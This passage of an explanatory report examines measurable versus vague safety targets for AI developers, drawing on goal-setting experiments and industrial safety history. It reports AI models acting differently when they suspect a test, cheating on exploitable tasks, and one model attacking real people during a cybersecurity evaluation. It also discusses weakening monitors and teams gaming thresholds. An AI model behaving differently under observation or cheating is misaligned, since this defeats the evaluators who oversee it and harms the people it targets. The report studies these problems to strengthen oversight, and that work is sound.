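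Feedback can also be slow. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. In a month, a team could run 1,440 half-hour experiments in sequence, but only 15 two-day experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where researchers can get feedback more easily.

A good score on the known failures can therefore overstate progress on alignment. In one part of the study, an AI agent trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, close to the released version's 72 percent. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so these scores don't show that the agent had done most of the work of aligning the model, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying the result to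 alignment overall.

### When experts disagree about what is promising

Much alignment research has no score. A manager who asks whether a plan for detecting hidden goals is any good has to rely on people's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistent that judgement is. Ten safety researchers rated 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs who discussed their disagreements.

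At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose to 68 percent. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time.

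The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The others were too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

For human teams, the disagreement among the researchers matters more than the models' low scores. Some of it came from misreading, which discussion can fix. But in 23 percent of disagreements the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. If a team's goal were to "pursue the most promising way to detect deception", one adviser could say it was on course while another said it was off course. The 77 percent figure also comes from pairs with an unusually clear favourite,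 and it measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the projects to find out who was right.

The researchers might have agreed more if they had taken longer. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and argued that neither they nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. A research manager would normally spend longer before committing a team for six months.

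Mistakes in judging alignment research are most dangerous when nobody notices them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish between failing to find a way to align the next model and wrongly believing that one has been found. In the first case, the developer knows it has failed and can hold the model back. In the second, the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI agents have spotted, so the developer goes ahead with false confidence.

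### Models that suspect a test

The results of tests on AI models increasingly depend on whether the model knows it is being tested. A model's ability to recognise this is called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

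A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. It found them in 43 percent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the model's good results are slightly flattering or very misleading.

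What matters for feedback is whether the model behaves in the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Let a be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, t the rate at which it misbehaves when it suspects one, and r the rate when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

This table uses invented figures for a model that suspects it is being tested in 90 percent of tests and never in real use.

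| | Misbehaves when it suspects a test | Misbehaves when it doesn't | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| After training | 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |

A team aiming to halve the measured rate would have easily exceeded its goal without making users any safer. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, t and r would be equal, and the measured rate would be correct however often the model suspected one.

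A small experiment from November suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it, but it reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34 percent to 7 percent.

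Fable 5.2 had also cheated very little on most tasks in a larger benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flaws that a model could exploit. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it shows how a developer could see cheating fall and have trouble telling whether the model had become more honest or better at recognising tests.

Feedback from real use would avoid this problem, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there. Developers collect some of it with monitors, usually other AI models that review what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. But AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. It also states that "Alignment is not solved".

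### Low risk for the wrong reason

A developer might hope to combine this evidence into one judgement about risk and use it as feedback. Anthropic does something similar in its Risk Reports. In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

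In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

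This makes the overall rating poor feedback for an alignment team. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the rating would be low whether the team had done excellent work or none, and it could rise as models become more capable, even if the team's work was improving.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is reassuring only if someone has checked that the methods can detect high risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

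The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. More access might have made them more or less confident in Anthropic's methods.

### The case for using imperfect measures

A safety team is still better off with measures. Without them, its members couldn't tell whether last month's work had made any difference, and their company could more easily put a launch date ahead of their concerns. Anthropic's alignment staff have had no dated public goal to compare their progress with since the company retired the last one.

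Bad results are also informative, even when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model thought the situation was artificial.

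Anthropic is more cautious, saying that what a single bad audit result shows depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. That caution is sensible, but the AISI case involved real people.

A model's record after release can provide feedback too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found several of the supporting arguments in an earlier Anthropic report weak, but agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful for ordinary failures, but a developer can't responsibly wait for a catastrophe to learn that its tests were wrong.

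So imperfect measures do beat none, provided that people give a pass much less weight than a failure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a test catches 30 percent of misaligned models without ever accusing an aligned one. If the model fails, it is certainly misaligned. If it passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7 percent

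With a test that catches 90 percent, a pass would lower the chance to about 1 percent. A developer could therefore learn more by improving the test than by passing it again.

A lab could set a measurable goal for detecting hidden flaws in models. One team could secretly train ten models, each with a different hidden flaw, and a second team could aim to identify nine of them by a set date without flagging any of the normal models mixed in. The second team would get accurate feedback because the first team would know the answers. It would still be uncertain whether flaws planted on purpose resemble those that arise by accident.

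## What harm can measurable safety targets do?

Measurable targets can lead people to neglect whatever the targets leave out, take bigger risks or misreport their results. Experimental evidence supports all three effects, though later studies of misreporting disagree. The danger for AI companies is probably greatest when a launch depends on a score that staff can improve without making the model safer.

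### The case against goals

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that specific, difficult goals raise performance, but argues that researchers have overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. It compares goals to a prescription-strength drug and offers managers a "warning label" of ten questions to ask before setting a goal. The table lists the paper's main criticisms, and the last column is an inference about AI companies.

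| Charge | Support they offer | How it might look in AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Proofreaders with a goal for one kind of error missed others | A team blocks the attacks on its list and overlooks a new one |
| Risk-taking | People with specific, hard goals chose riskier gambles | A team relies on an untested safeguard because nothing else would be ready in time |
| Cheating | Students overstated their scores | A team repeats a test until the model passes |
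| Damaged culture | Mostly argument and company scandals | Staff learn that nobody asks how they reached a number |
| Less learning | Goals hurt performance on some complex tasks, as with the air-traffic trainees | A team never tries a second method |

Of the examples Ordóñez and colleagues give, the Ford Pinto is the closest to AI safety. In the late 1960s Ford wanted a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when hit from behind. Ordóñez and colleagues link the fires to 53 deaths and write that executives judged lawsuits cheaper than a repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz had already disputed parts of this familiar story in 1991, including the purpose of Ford's cost calculation.

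Even if the story is accurate, it isn't evidence against specific safety targets, because Ford set targets for weight, price and speed to market but none for safety. An AI company with a launch date and only a vague safety aim is in a similar position, so the Pinto case could equally support setting a measurable safety target.

A more direct warning comes from the retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. The staff met it partly by charging customers for work their cars didn't need. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, report that Californian investigators found unnecessary repairs 90 percent of the time. The staff raised their sales without doing what the company presumably wanted, which was to fix more cars. A safety team with a quota for weaknesses found could similarly report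 one weakness in five slightly different forms.

Ordóñez and colleagues also describe a chief executive whose bonus depends on meeting goals. The executive might choose some goals that are easy enough to guarantee the bonus and others so hard that the executive doesn't intend to meet them. The average difficulty looks reasonable, but neither kind makes anyone work harder. A list of safety targets could look ambitious in the same way, by mixing easy targets with ones that nobody intends to meet.

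### Errors outside the goal

*Task Revision*, a 1990 paper by Staw and Boettger, reports the experiment on narrowed attention. Students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a business college brochure, that contained grammar mistakes and obvious content mistakes. Some students had the goal of correcting the grammar, some had the goal of correcting the content, and others were told to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of mistake.

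Goal-setting theory predicts that specific targets narrow attention. A student checking grammar might fix a comma but miss that the sentence puts the college in the wrong city. Likewise, a tester counting successful jailbreaks might not record that the model revealed a stranger's address.

The vague instruction worked because the students already knew what a good brochure looks like and could spot both kinds of mistake. "Make the model safe" could work just as well for dangers that any competent tester would recognise. It would help less with a model that hides its abilities, because a tester can examine the evidence and see nothing wrong.

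Giving people a separate goal for each thing that matters doesn't always stop them from neglecting one of them. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a stock-picking experiment by Gilliland and Landis in which people had goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. A safety team with one target for the number of tests and another for their thoroughness might likewise run more tests less thoroughly, particularly if only the number is easy to measure.

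### Nine words in a minute

Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether goals make people lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, they gave 154 undergraduates a new set of seven letters and one minute to make as many words as they could. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had managed. People in a third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it.

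The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine valid words. They believed nobody could connect their reports with their workbooks, but each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra round, which let the researchers match the two without learning anyone's name. The paid group started with $14 in an envelope and returned whatever they said they hadn't earned.

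| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with exactly eight words that students reported as nine or more | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Students with goals overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because a careless student would sometimes claim too little as well as too much. The students were also selective, since only one in the paid group took money for a round that they admitted missing, and that student took one dollar.

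The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. The percentages in the third row represent 6, 10 and 16 people. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, if the unpaid goal made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the unpaid goal and no goal would still appear about 10 percent of the time. The two groups with goals didn't differ significantly from each other either.

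The goals also did not significantly increase the number of words. Schweitzer and colleagues think this was because one minute gave people little chance to persist. The students with goals therefore made more false claims without clearly performing better, though even in the paid group, about seven in ten never overstated a result.

### One word short, or half a percent

The last row of the table may matter most for AI companies. Students were most tempted when they had narrowly missed their goal, and developers are in a similar position when their model narrowly fails a safety threshold just before launch.

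Nobody at the company would have to lie. Suppose the rule is that a model must answer fewer than 5 percent of forbidden questions, as in xAI's framework, and that the model's true rate is 5.5 percent. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, it has about a 22 percent chance of passing by luck. If the team draws a new sample each time it fails, then

chance of passing at least once in k tries = 1 − (1 − 0.22)ᵏ

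After five tries, the chance is about 71 percent. The team might have a respectable reason for every new sample, such as a few badly worded questions in the last one. If it reports only the pass, readers will believe that the model met the threshold.

A model that answered 20 percent of the questions would have almost no chance of passing this way. But for a model near the threshold, the published result may depend more on how many times the team tested than on how safe the model is. A team with only a vague aim has no threshold to pass, but it also has no rule against releasing a model that answers 20 percent.

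### Locke and Latham's reply

Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They complained that the case against goals consisted largely of anecdotes, and said they had been among the first to warn managers of the dangers. According to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, they also told the critics to "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". They responded more mildly to the word experiment, saying "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

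Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, conceded that it wasn't typical. They argued that this was because researchers had hardly looked, since most goal-setting experiments give participants no chance to cheat. They also compared the anecdotes to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx, which weren't proof but deserved investigation. Latham and Locke responded again in *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (2009).

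Locke and Latham had a point about the anecdotes. Stories of companies that set hard goals and then failed are easy to find, but they don't show how many companies set hard goals and did well. The rejoinder added more of these stories, including one about General Motors, which had 28.2 percent of the US market in 2002 and set a goal of 29 percent. Executives wore pins with the number on them, and the company offered interest-free loans to win sales while losing money on its cars. The goal may well have encouraged bad decisions, but nobody knows how the company would have done without it.

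The critics were right about the experiments, however. If a researcher counts the words and participants have nothing else to do, the experiment can't detect cheating or neglected duties. The meta-analyses behind goal-setting theory therefore provide much more evidence about the benefits of goals than about their costs. Ordóñez and colleagues expect goals to do most harm where people's results depend on one another, monitoring is difficult and cheating is possible. Much alignment research fits that description, but restricting access to a model's weights does not.

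### Do goals reliably make people cheat?

Later experiments did give people the opportunity to cheat, and their results conflict. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes one with 159 undergraduates in which high goals produced more cheaters. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended a US experiment, probably the same one. The 101 participants were told to do their best, given consistently high goals, or given goals that rose each round. Keith did not find the expected effect on unethical behaviour, but with roughly a third of the participants in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Rising goals did make people less committed to the goals and more likely to see them as unfair. The same could happen in a safety team whose target gets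 harder every time the team meets it.

*Managing in the new normal*, a larger experiment on remote work, found that people lied more in the second work session than in the first, whatever type of goal they had.

One explanation is that targets do most damage when combined with other pressures. *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised June 2026) separated the effects of targets, pay and comparison with other people. Targets alone produced minimal cheating. This is only partly reassuring for AI companies, where a safety target may well come with a launch date, a bonus and a rival whose scores are public.

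The type of goal may matter too. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without lowering performance, while harder outcome goals increased unethical behaviour. In two student experiments reported in *Under Pressure to Achieve*, people cheated less when their instructions emphasised mastering the task and gave them some autonomy. Learning goals already looked better suited to safety problems that researchers have no known method for solving. They may also discourage false reporting, since a researcher who has to explain why four designs failed would have little reason to pretend that one worked.

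### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

Factories and building sites have decades of experience with safety targets, and one common target is a low rate of reported injuries. The difficulty is that

reported injuries = actual injuries × share that workers report

Suppose a factory has 20 injuries a year and workers report 80 percent of them, so the official count is 16. Managers want to reduce it to 12. They can do this by preventing five injuries, since 80 percent of 15 is 12. But the count will also fall to 12 if workers who don't want to cost their team a bonus report only 60 percent of the 20 injuries. The factory would look just as safe in the second case as in the first, but it would still have 20 injuries, and managers would hear about four fewer of them than before.

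It is uncertain how often this happens. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimated that 22 percent of manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. It found only two studies of whether such programmes affected injury reporting, and neither showed a link. Experts and industry officials nevertheless thought that these rewards could discourage workers from reporting injuries. Underreporting is hard to study because the official injury records may be incomplete.

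An accurate injury rate can also mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as evidence that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and a company can reduce those without inspecting its pressure valves. Similarly, an AI company could halve the number of rude or mistaken answers its model gives and learn nothing about whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

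Goals for safe behaviour work differently, because an observer can count what people do before anyone gets hurt. Komaki, Barwick and Scott trained workers in two departments of a food factory to follow specific safe practices and posted the results where everyone could see them (*A Behavioral Approach to Occupational Safety*, 1978). The share of actions judged safe rose from 70 to 96 percent in one department and from 78 to 99 percent in the other. When the feedback stopped, both fell to just over 70 percent. At a farm-machinery manufacturer, Reber and Wallin found that training plus a goal improved safe behaviour more than training alone, and that adding feedback improved it further (*The Effects of Training, Goal Setting, and Knowledge of Results on Safe Behavior*, 1984).

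For AI companies, a target of "fewer than ten reported incidents this year" resembles the injury rate. A target to "investigate every reported incident within two days" resembles the factory's safe practices, and gives nobody a reason to hide an incident unless the team has more reports than it can handle. But goals for behaviour work only if the behaviour prevents harm. Factory managers know that machine guards protect workers' fingers, but nobody has comparable knowledge about alignment. That lack of knowledge was also the weakness of Anthropic's retired alignment goal.

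### Safety scores that rise with ability

A team can also meet an honest safety target without doing any safety work. Richard Ren and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it across dozens of models.

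Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, closely followed models' general capability. A model that knows more will usually recognise more false statements, so it scores better on truthfulness whether or not anyone has tried to make it honest. Other benchmarks, including some for power-seeking behaviour, didn't improve with capability. Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, tended to increase as models became more capable. Presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety is called "safetywashing".

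To illustrate how this affects a target, suppose, with invented figures, that the expected safety score across many models is 20 + 0.8 × the capability score.

| Model | Capability | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| This year's, with no safety work | 75 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| This year's, with safety work | 75 | 80 | 86 | +6 |

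A company that had promised a score of 80 would keep its promise by training a larger model. The safety team contributed the 6 points in the last row, so a target for that difference would measure the team's work better than a target for the score.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer wrong answers about medicine, their users are safer. But the company was going to build a more capable model anyway, so the target doesn't make users any safer than they would have been without it.

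The models in the study are now old, and researchers have since designed tests to address this problem. In 2025 Ren and colleagues released MASK, the honesty test that xAI later used for one of its thresholds. Because MASK compares a model's answers with its apparent beliefs, greater knowledge alone doesn't raise the honesty score. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. A developer can still set a lenient target on a better benchmark, as xAI did.

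### A limit on how well a model predicts text

The latest argument over a measurable target concerns AI capability. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

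Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that models may not go below without further safeguards.

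Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that any developer can calculate, and it avoids arguments about what counts as AGI. On December 4, however, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued against relying on the measure. Kaplan objected that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

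A developer might game a perplexity target by making a model less confident. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 every time, for a perplexity of 1.11. If the developer adjusts it to give that word 0.5 and spread the rest over many others, the perplexity rises to 2. The model then looks much weaker, but its first choice is still correct every time.

The objection about reinforcement learning is more troubling, because the problem could arise without anyone cheating. A model can get better at writing software or breaking into computers by practising those tasks, without getting better at predicting ordinary text. If the limit covered only prediction, competing developers would have a strong incentive to put more effort into practice. Abilities that the limit didn't measure would then be neglected across the industry, as the errors outside the goal were in the proofreading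 experiment.

Kaplan also offered to collaborate, so the disagreement is more about which measure to use than whether developers should slow down. Other measures also have weaknesses. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI research is closer to what people fear, but METR and Anthropic had trouble telling whether models had crossed it. Perplexity is easier to calculate but less directly related to the danger. Using several measures together would be harder to game than using either one alone, but developers would have to agree on what to do when the results conflicted.

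### Compared with what?

Vague aims do harm that is much harder to document. Investigators could find customers who had paid for unnecessary repairs after Sears set a quota. But if a company promises only to take safety seriously and then moves its testers to a product launch, there may be no false report or missed deadline to find. Scandals about specific goals may be common partly because those goals leave more evidence when they do harm.

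A hypothetical company sets a target that outside testers should need ten hours to break its model's safeguards. Its engineers tune the safeguards against those testers' favourite methods and reach ten hours, although someone with a new method would need only four. A second company aims to be as robust as it can, gets busy, and stays at two hours. The first company has exaggerated its progress, but its model is still harder to break than the second company's. An outsider can also expose the exaggeration by hiring different testers, which is possible only because the first company made a claim that can be tested.

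The first company could still cause more harm if its leaders trust the ten-hour figure. They might release a more dangerous model than they otherwise would, or cancel a second layer of protection. The second company's leaders have no impressive number to rely on, so they might be more careful, but they might also release the same model without thinking about it.

The harm from a measurable target therefore depends heavily on how people use the result. A misleading score may waste a few weeks if engineers use it only to decide what to work on next, but it could be disastrous as the sole condition for releasing a model, because that is when the pressure to pass is greatest and a false pass does the most damage. For that use, a bad target can be worse than none, particularly in alignment, where even honest feedback is unreliable. In routine work such as restricting access to model weights, cheating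 is easier to catch, and the larger danger is probably that a company with only a vague aim never does the work.

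## How can a broad aim and specific goals work together?

A broad aim can give people a reason to set specific goals and help them decide which to set. Goal-setting theory doesn't treat the two as conflicting, but it doesn't clearly recommend combining them. Carton (2018), in *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, notes that the evidence was so mixed in 2009 that Locke and Latham took no formal position on whether leaders should present their most distant goals alongside short-term ones.

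### What a vision adds

Kirkpatrick and Locke (1996), in *Direct and indirect effects of three core charismatic leadership components*, tested the effect of a vision in the laboratory. Two trained actors played the head of a printing company, for whom 282 business students assembled binders. Some students heard a vision of high-quality work and others didn't. Some got practical advice on how to do the task. The actors also varied how enthusiastically they spoke.

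The vision affected many of the students' attitudes but had only a weak effect on the quality of their work. The practical advice affected both quality and quantity. Enthusiasm made the actors seem more charismatic and had no other effect.

Kirkpatrick and Locke did not find the indirect effects they tested for. In an exploratory analysis, however, the vision and the advice each influenced the goals students set themselves and their self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do a particular task), and both of these then influenced performance. This is a plausible account of how a vision works, but it needs confirmation because exploratory analyses can easily pick up chance patterns.

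If this account is right, a speech about safe AGI helps when it leads an engineer to set a specific goal, such as finishing her review of the access records by Friday. If she agrees with the speech but sets no goal, her work may not change much.

### A distant goal needs nearer ones

A specific goal can also be too far away to help. Latham and Seijts (1999), in *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, paid 39 young adults for each toy they made. Those with only a distant goal earned significantly less than those told to do their best. Those who had short-term goals as well as a distant one earned the most.

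Latham and Seijts think the short-term goals helped mainly by providing information. Suppose a worker who wants to make 40 toys in a day also has a goal of five an hour. If she makes only three in the first hour, she knows then that she should try another method. Without the hourly goal, she might not realise until the afternoon. Self-efficacy rose only in the group with short-term goals, and people with higher self-efficacy tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.45).

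The experiment had about 13 people per group, which is too few to establish much by itself, but other experiments had similar results. Bandura and Schunk (1981) found that children made rapid progress in arithmetic when they had short-term goals, while distant goals had no demonstrable effect. The children with short-term goals also became good at judging which problems they could solve. *The effects of proximal and distal goals on strategy development* reports an experiment in which groups with both short-term and distant goals outperformed groups with only a distant one. The groups with both put more effort into developing strategies and set themselves harder goals.

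If an AI company replaces "safe AGI" with a target eighteen months away, performance could get worse unless its staff also have goals for the coming weeks.

Short-term goals are easiest to set when people know which steps lead to the final goal. Seijts and Latham give the example of John Naber, who won four swimming gold medals at the 1976 Olympics after years of trying to become a few hundredths of a second faster at a time. A security team can similarly divide a long list of repairs into short-term goals. But a team trying to discover how to detect deception can't tell how close it is to succeeding, so its short-term goals have to be about completing experiments.

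### How NASA connected the moon to daily work

Carton studied how NASA's leaders in the 1960s linked a broad aim to the work of about 400,000 people. Broad aims inspire people because they are grand and timeless, but those same qualities make it hard for employees to see how their daily tasks relate to the aims. Carton told Knowledge at Wharton that lofty talk can make employees cynical.

In Carton's account, President John F. Kennedy connected a broad aim to specific goals in four steps. He reduced NASA's three broad aims to one, advancing science by exploring the solar system. In May 1961 he gave the agency the concrete objective of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He then set three milestones: putting a person into orbit with the Mercury programme, practising docking in space with Gemini, and developing whatever else the landing required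 with Apollo. Finally, he linked the landing to the broad aim in his speeches, saying of the moon and planets that "new hopes for knowledge and peace are there".

The objective seemed unbelievable at first, since the country had managed only one short human spaceflight. NASA's leaders worked out thousands of steps to reach it, but the astronaut Neil Armstrong recalled that people who concentrated on these steps weren't thinking much about the final goal. The three milestones were easier to keep in mind. In 1967 the manager Owen Maynard added six more for the last stage and wrote them on blackboards around the Houston headquarters, in order from bottom to top.

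NASA employees came to describe their own jobs as putting a man on the moon. Charlie Mars, an electrical engineer, remembered that "we didn't want to go home at night". The most famous example, a janitor who supposedly told Kennedy he was putting a man on the moon, is probably a legend. Talking About Organizations' *Meaningfulness of Work* notes that the story has no source from around that time.

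Carton's case for having only a few milestones seems to conflict with the experiments on short-term goals, but the two may apply at different levels. A company could have three milestones that everyone knows, while each engineer has a new goal every week. The outcomes studied also differ, since Carton looked at how meaningful people found their work, while Latham and Seijts measured how much people earned.

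### What the moon landing can't prove

Carton's evidence comes from archived documents, recordings and interviews. It shows that a broad aim, a dated objective and daily work can fit together in a very large organisation, but not that connecting them caused the landing or even made people work better. The causes Carton describes are the ones employees gave, often years later. As Carton acknowledges, people with bad memories of NASA may be harder to find because the mission succeeded, and the Cold War gave everyone an unusual reason to work together.

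NASA's leaders were also less united than this account suggests, though employees evidently still found the goal inspiring. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, Kennedy told the agency's head, James Webb, in November 1962 that "I'm not that interested in space" and wanted to demonstrate American power to the world. Webb did not think the landing should be NASA's top priority. In a letter published by NASA, he wrote that the programme's objective was to become "preeminent in all important aspects" of space, which was close to one of the aims Carton says Kennedy had already dropped. By September 1963, according to the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy privately worried that the programme would "look like a stunt" without a military use.

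The deadline also changed how NASA tested its rockets. In 1963 a new manager, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. To meet the deadline, he cut the planned unmanned test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three, and NASA flew only two. The gamble succeeded, but an AI company that drops tests to keep a launch date might not be as lucky. The deadline also couldn't speed up work on the lunar lander, which wasn't ready until the summer of 1969 because its designers had to solve basic technical problems that more money would not have solved any sooner.

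Kennedy's objective had one great advantage over "safe AGI" because everyone could see whether the astronauts had come home alive. But people who complete an objective may be left without a purpose. Webb feared this, and strategy+business' *A goal isn't a mission* quotes the historian John Logsdon's judgement that Apollo's effect on the later US space programme was "on balance" negative. An AI company that meets all its safety targets will similarly need a broader aim to choose the next ones.

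### From "safe AGI" to three teams

The company and figures in this example are invented. A developer whose mission is "safe AGI" wants to release a new model on December 1, 2027. In January, its leaders adopt a single company-wide objective of releasing the model on that date, but only if it is hard to steal, hard to misuse for biological weapons, and tested with methods whose blind spots the company understands.

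The launch and the safety conditions are in the same objective because, with separate goals, the launch team could succeed while the safety teams failed. Carton also suspects that employees lose sight of how their work fits together once an organisation has even two objectives.

Each safety team then receives its own goal. Ordóñez and colleagues recommend close supervision because goals can have side effects, so each goal comes with a check against gaming.

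| | Security team | Misuse-defence team | Alignment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of goal | Performance | Performance | Learning |
| Level | Cut the number of people who can copy the model's weights from 300 to 20 | Make testers need at least 40 hours to get past the safeguards, up from 10 | Try four different ways to detect hidden abilities, and find out what each one misses |
| Date | September 30 | October 31 | October 31 |
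| Feedback | Weekly count of people with access | Monthly attacks by testers new to the model | A trial every two months on models with planted flaws |
| Likely conflict | Researchers want convenient access | Strict safeguards block harmless questions | Launch work takes researchers away |
| Check against gaming | Outsiders try to copy the weights by any route | Three new groups each run one final test, and the company reports every result | An outside researcher confirms beforehand that the four methods really differ |
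| Main support | The logging trucks, and the toy experiment | The smaller effect of goals on outcomes they don't directly name | The phone-company experiment |

**Security.** Like the logging crews, this team knows how to do the work. Its leader estimates that without a target the team would reduce the number of people with access to about 60, so a target of 20 is difficult as well as specific. The short-term goals are 150 people by the end of March and 60 by the end of June. If 220 people still have access in late March, the team learns six months before the deadline that asking for volunteers isn't working. It can then start removing access from anyone who hasn't used it for a month.

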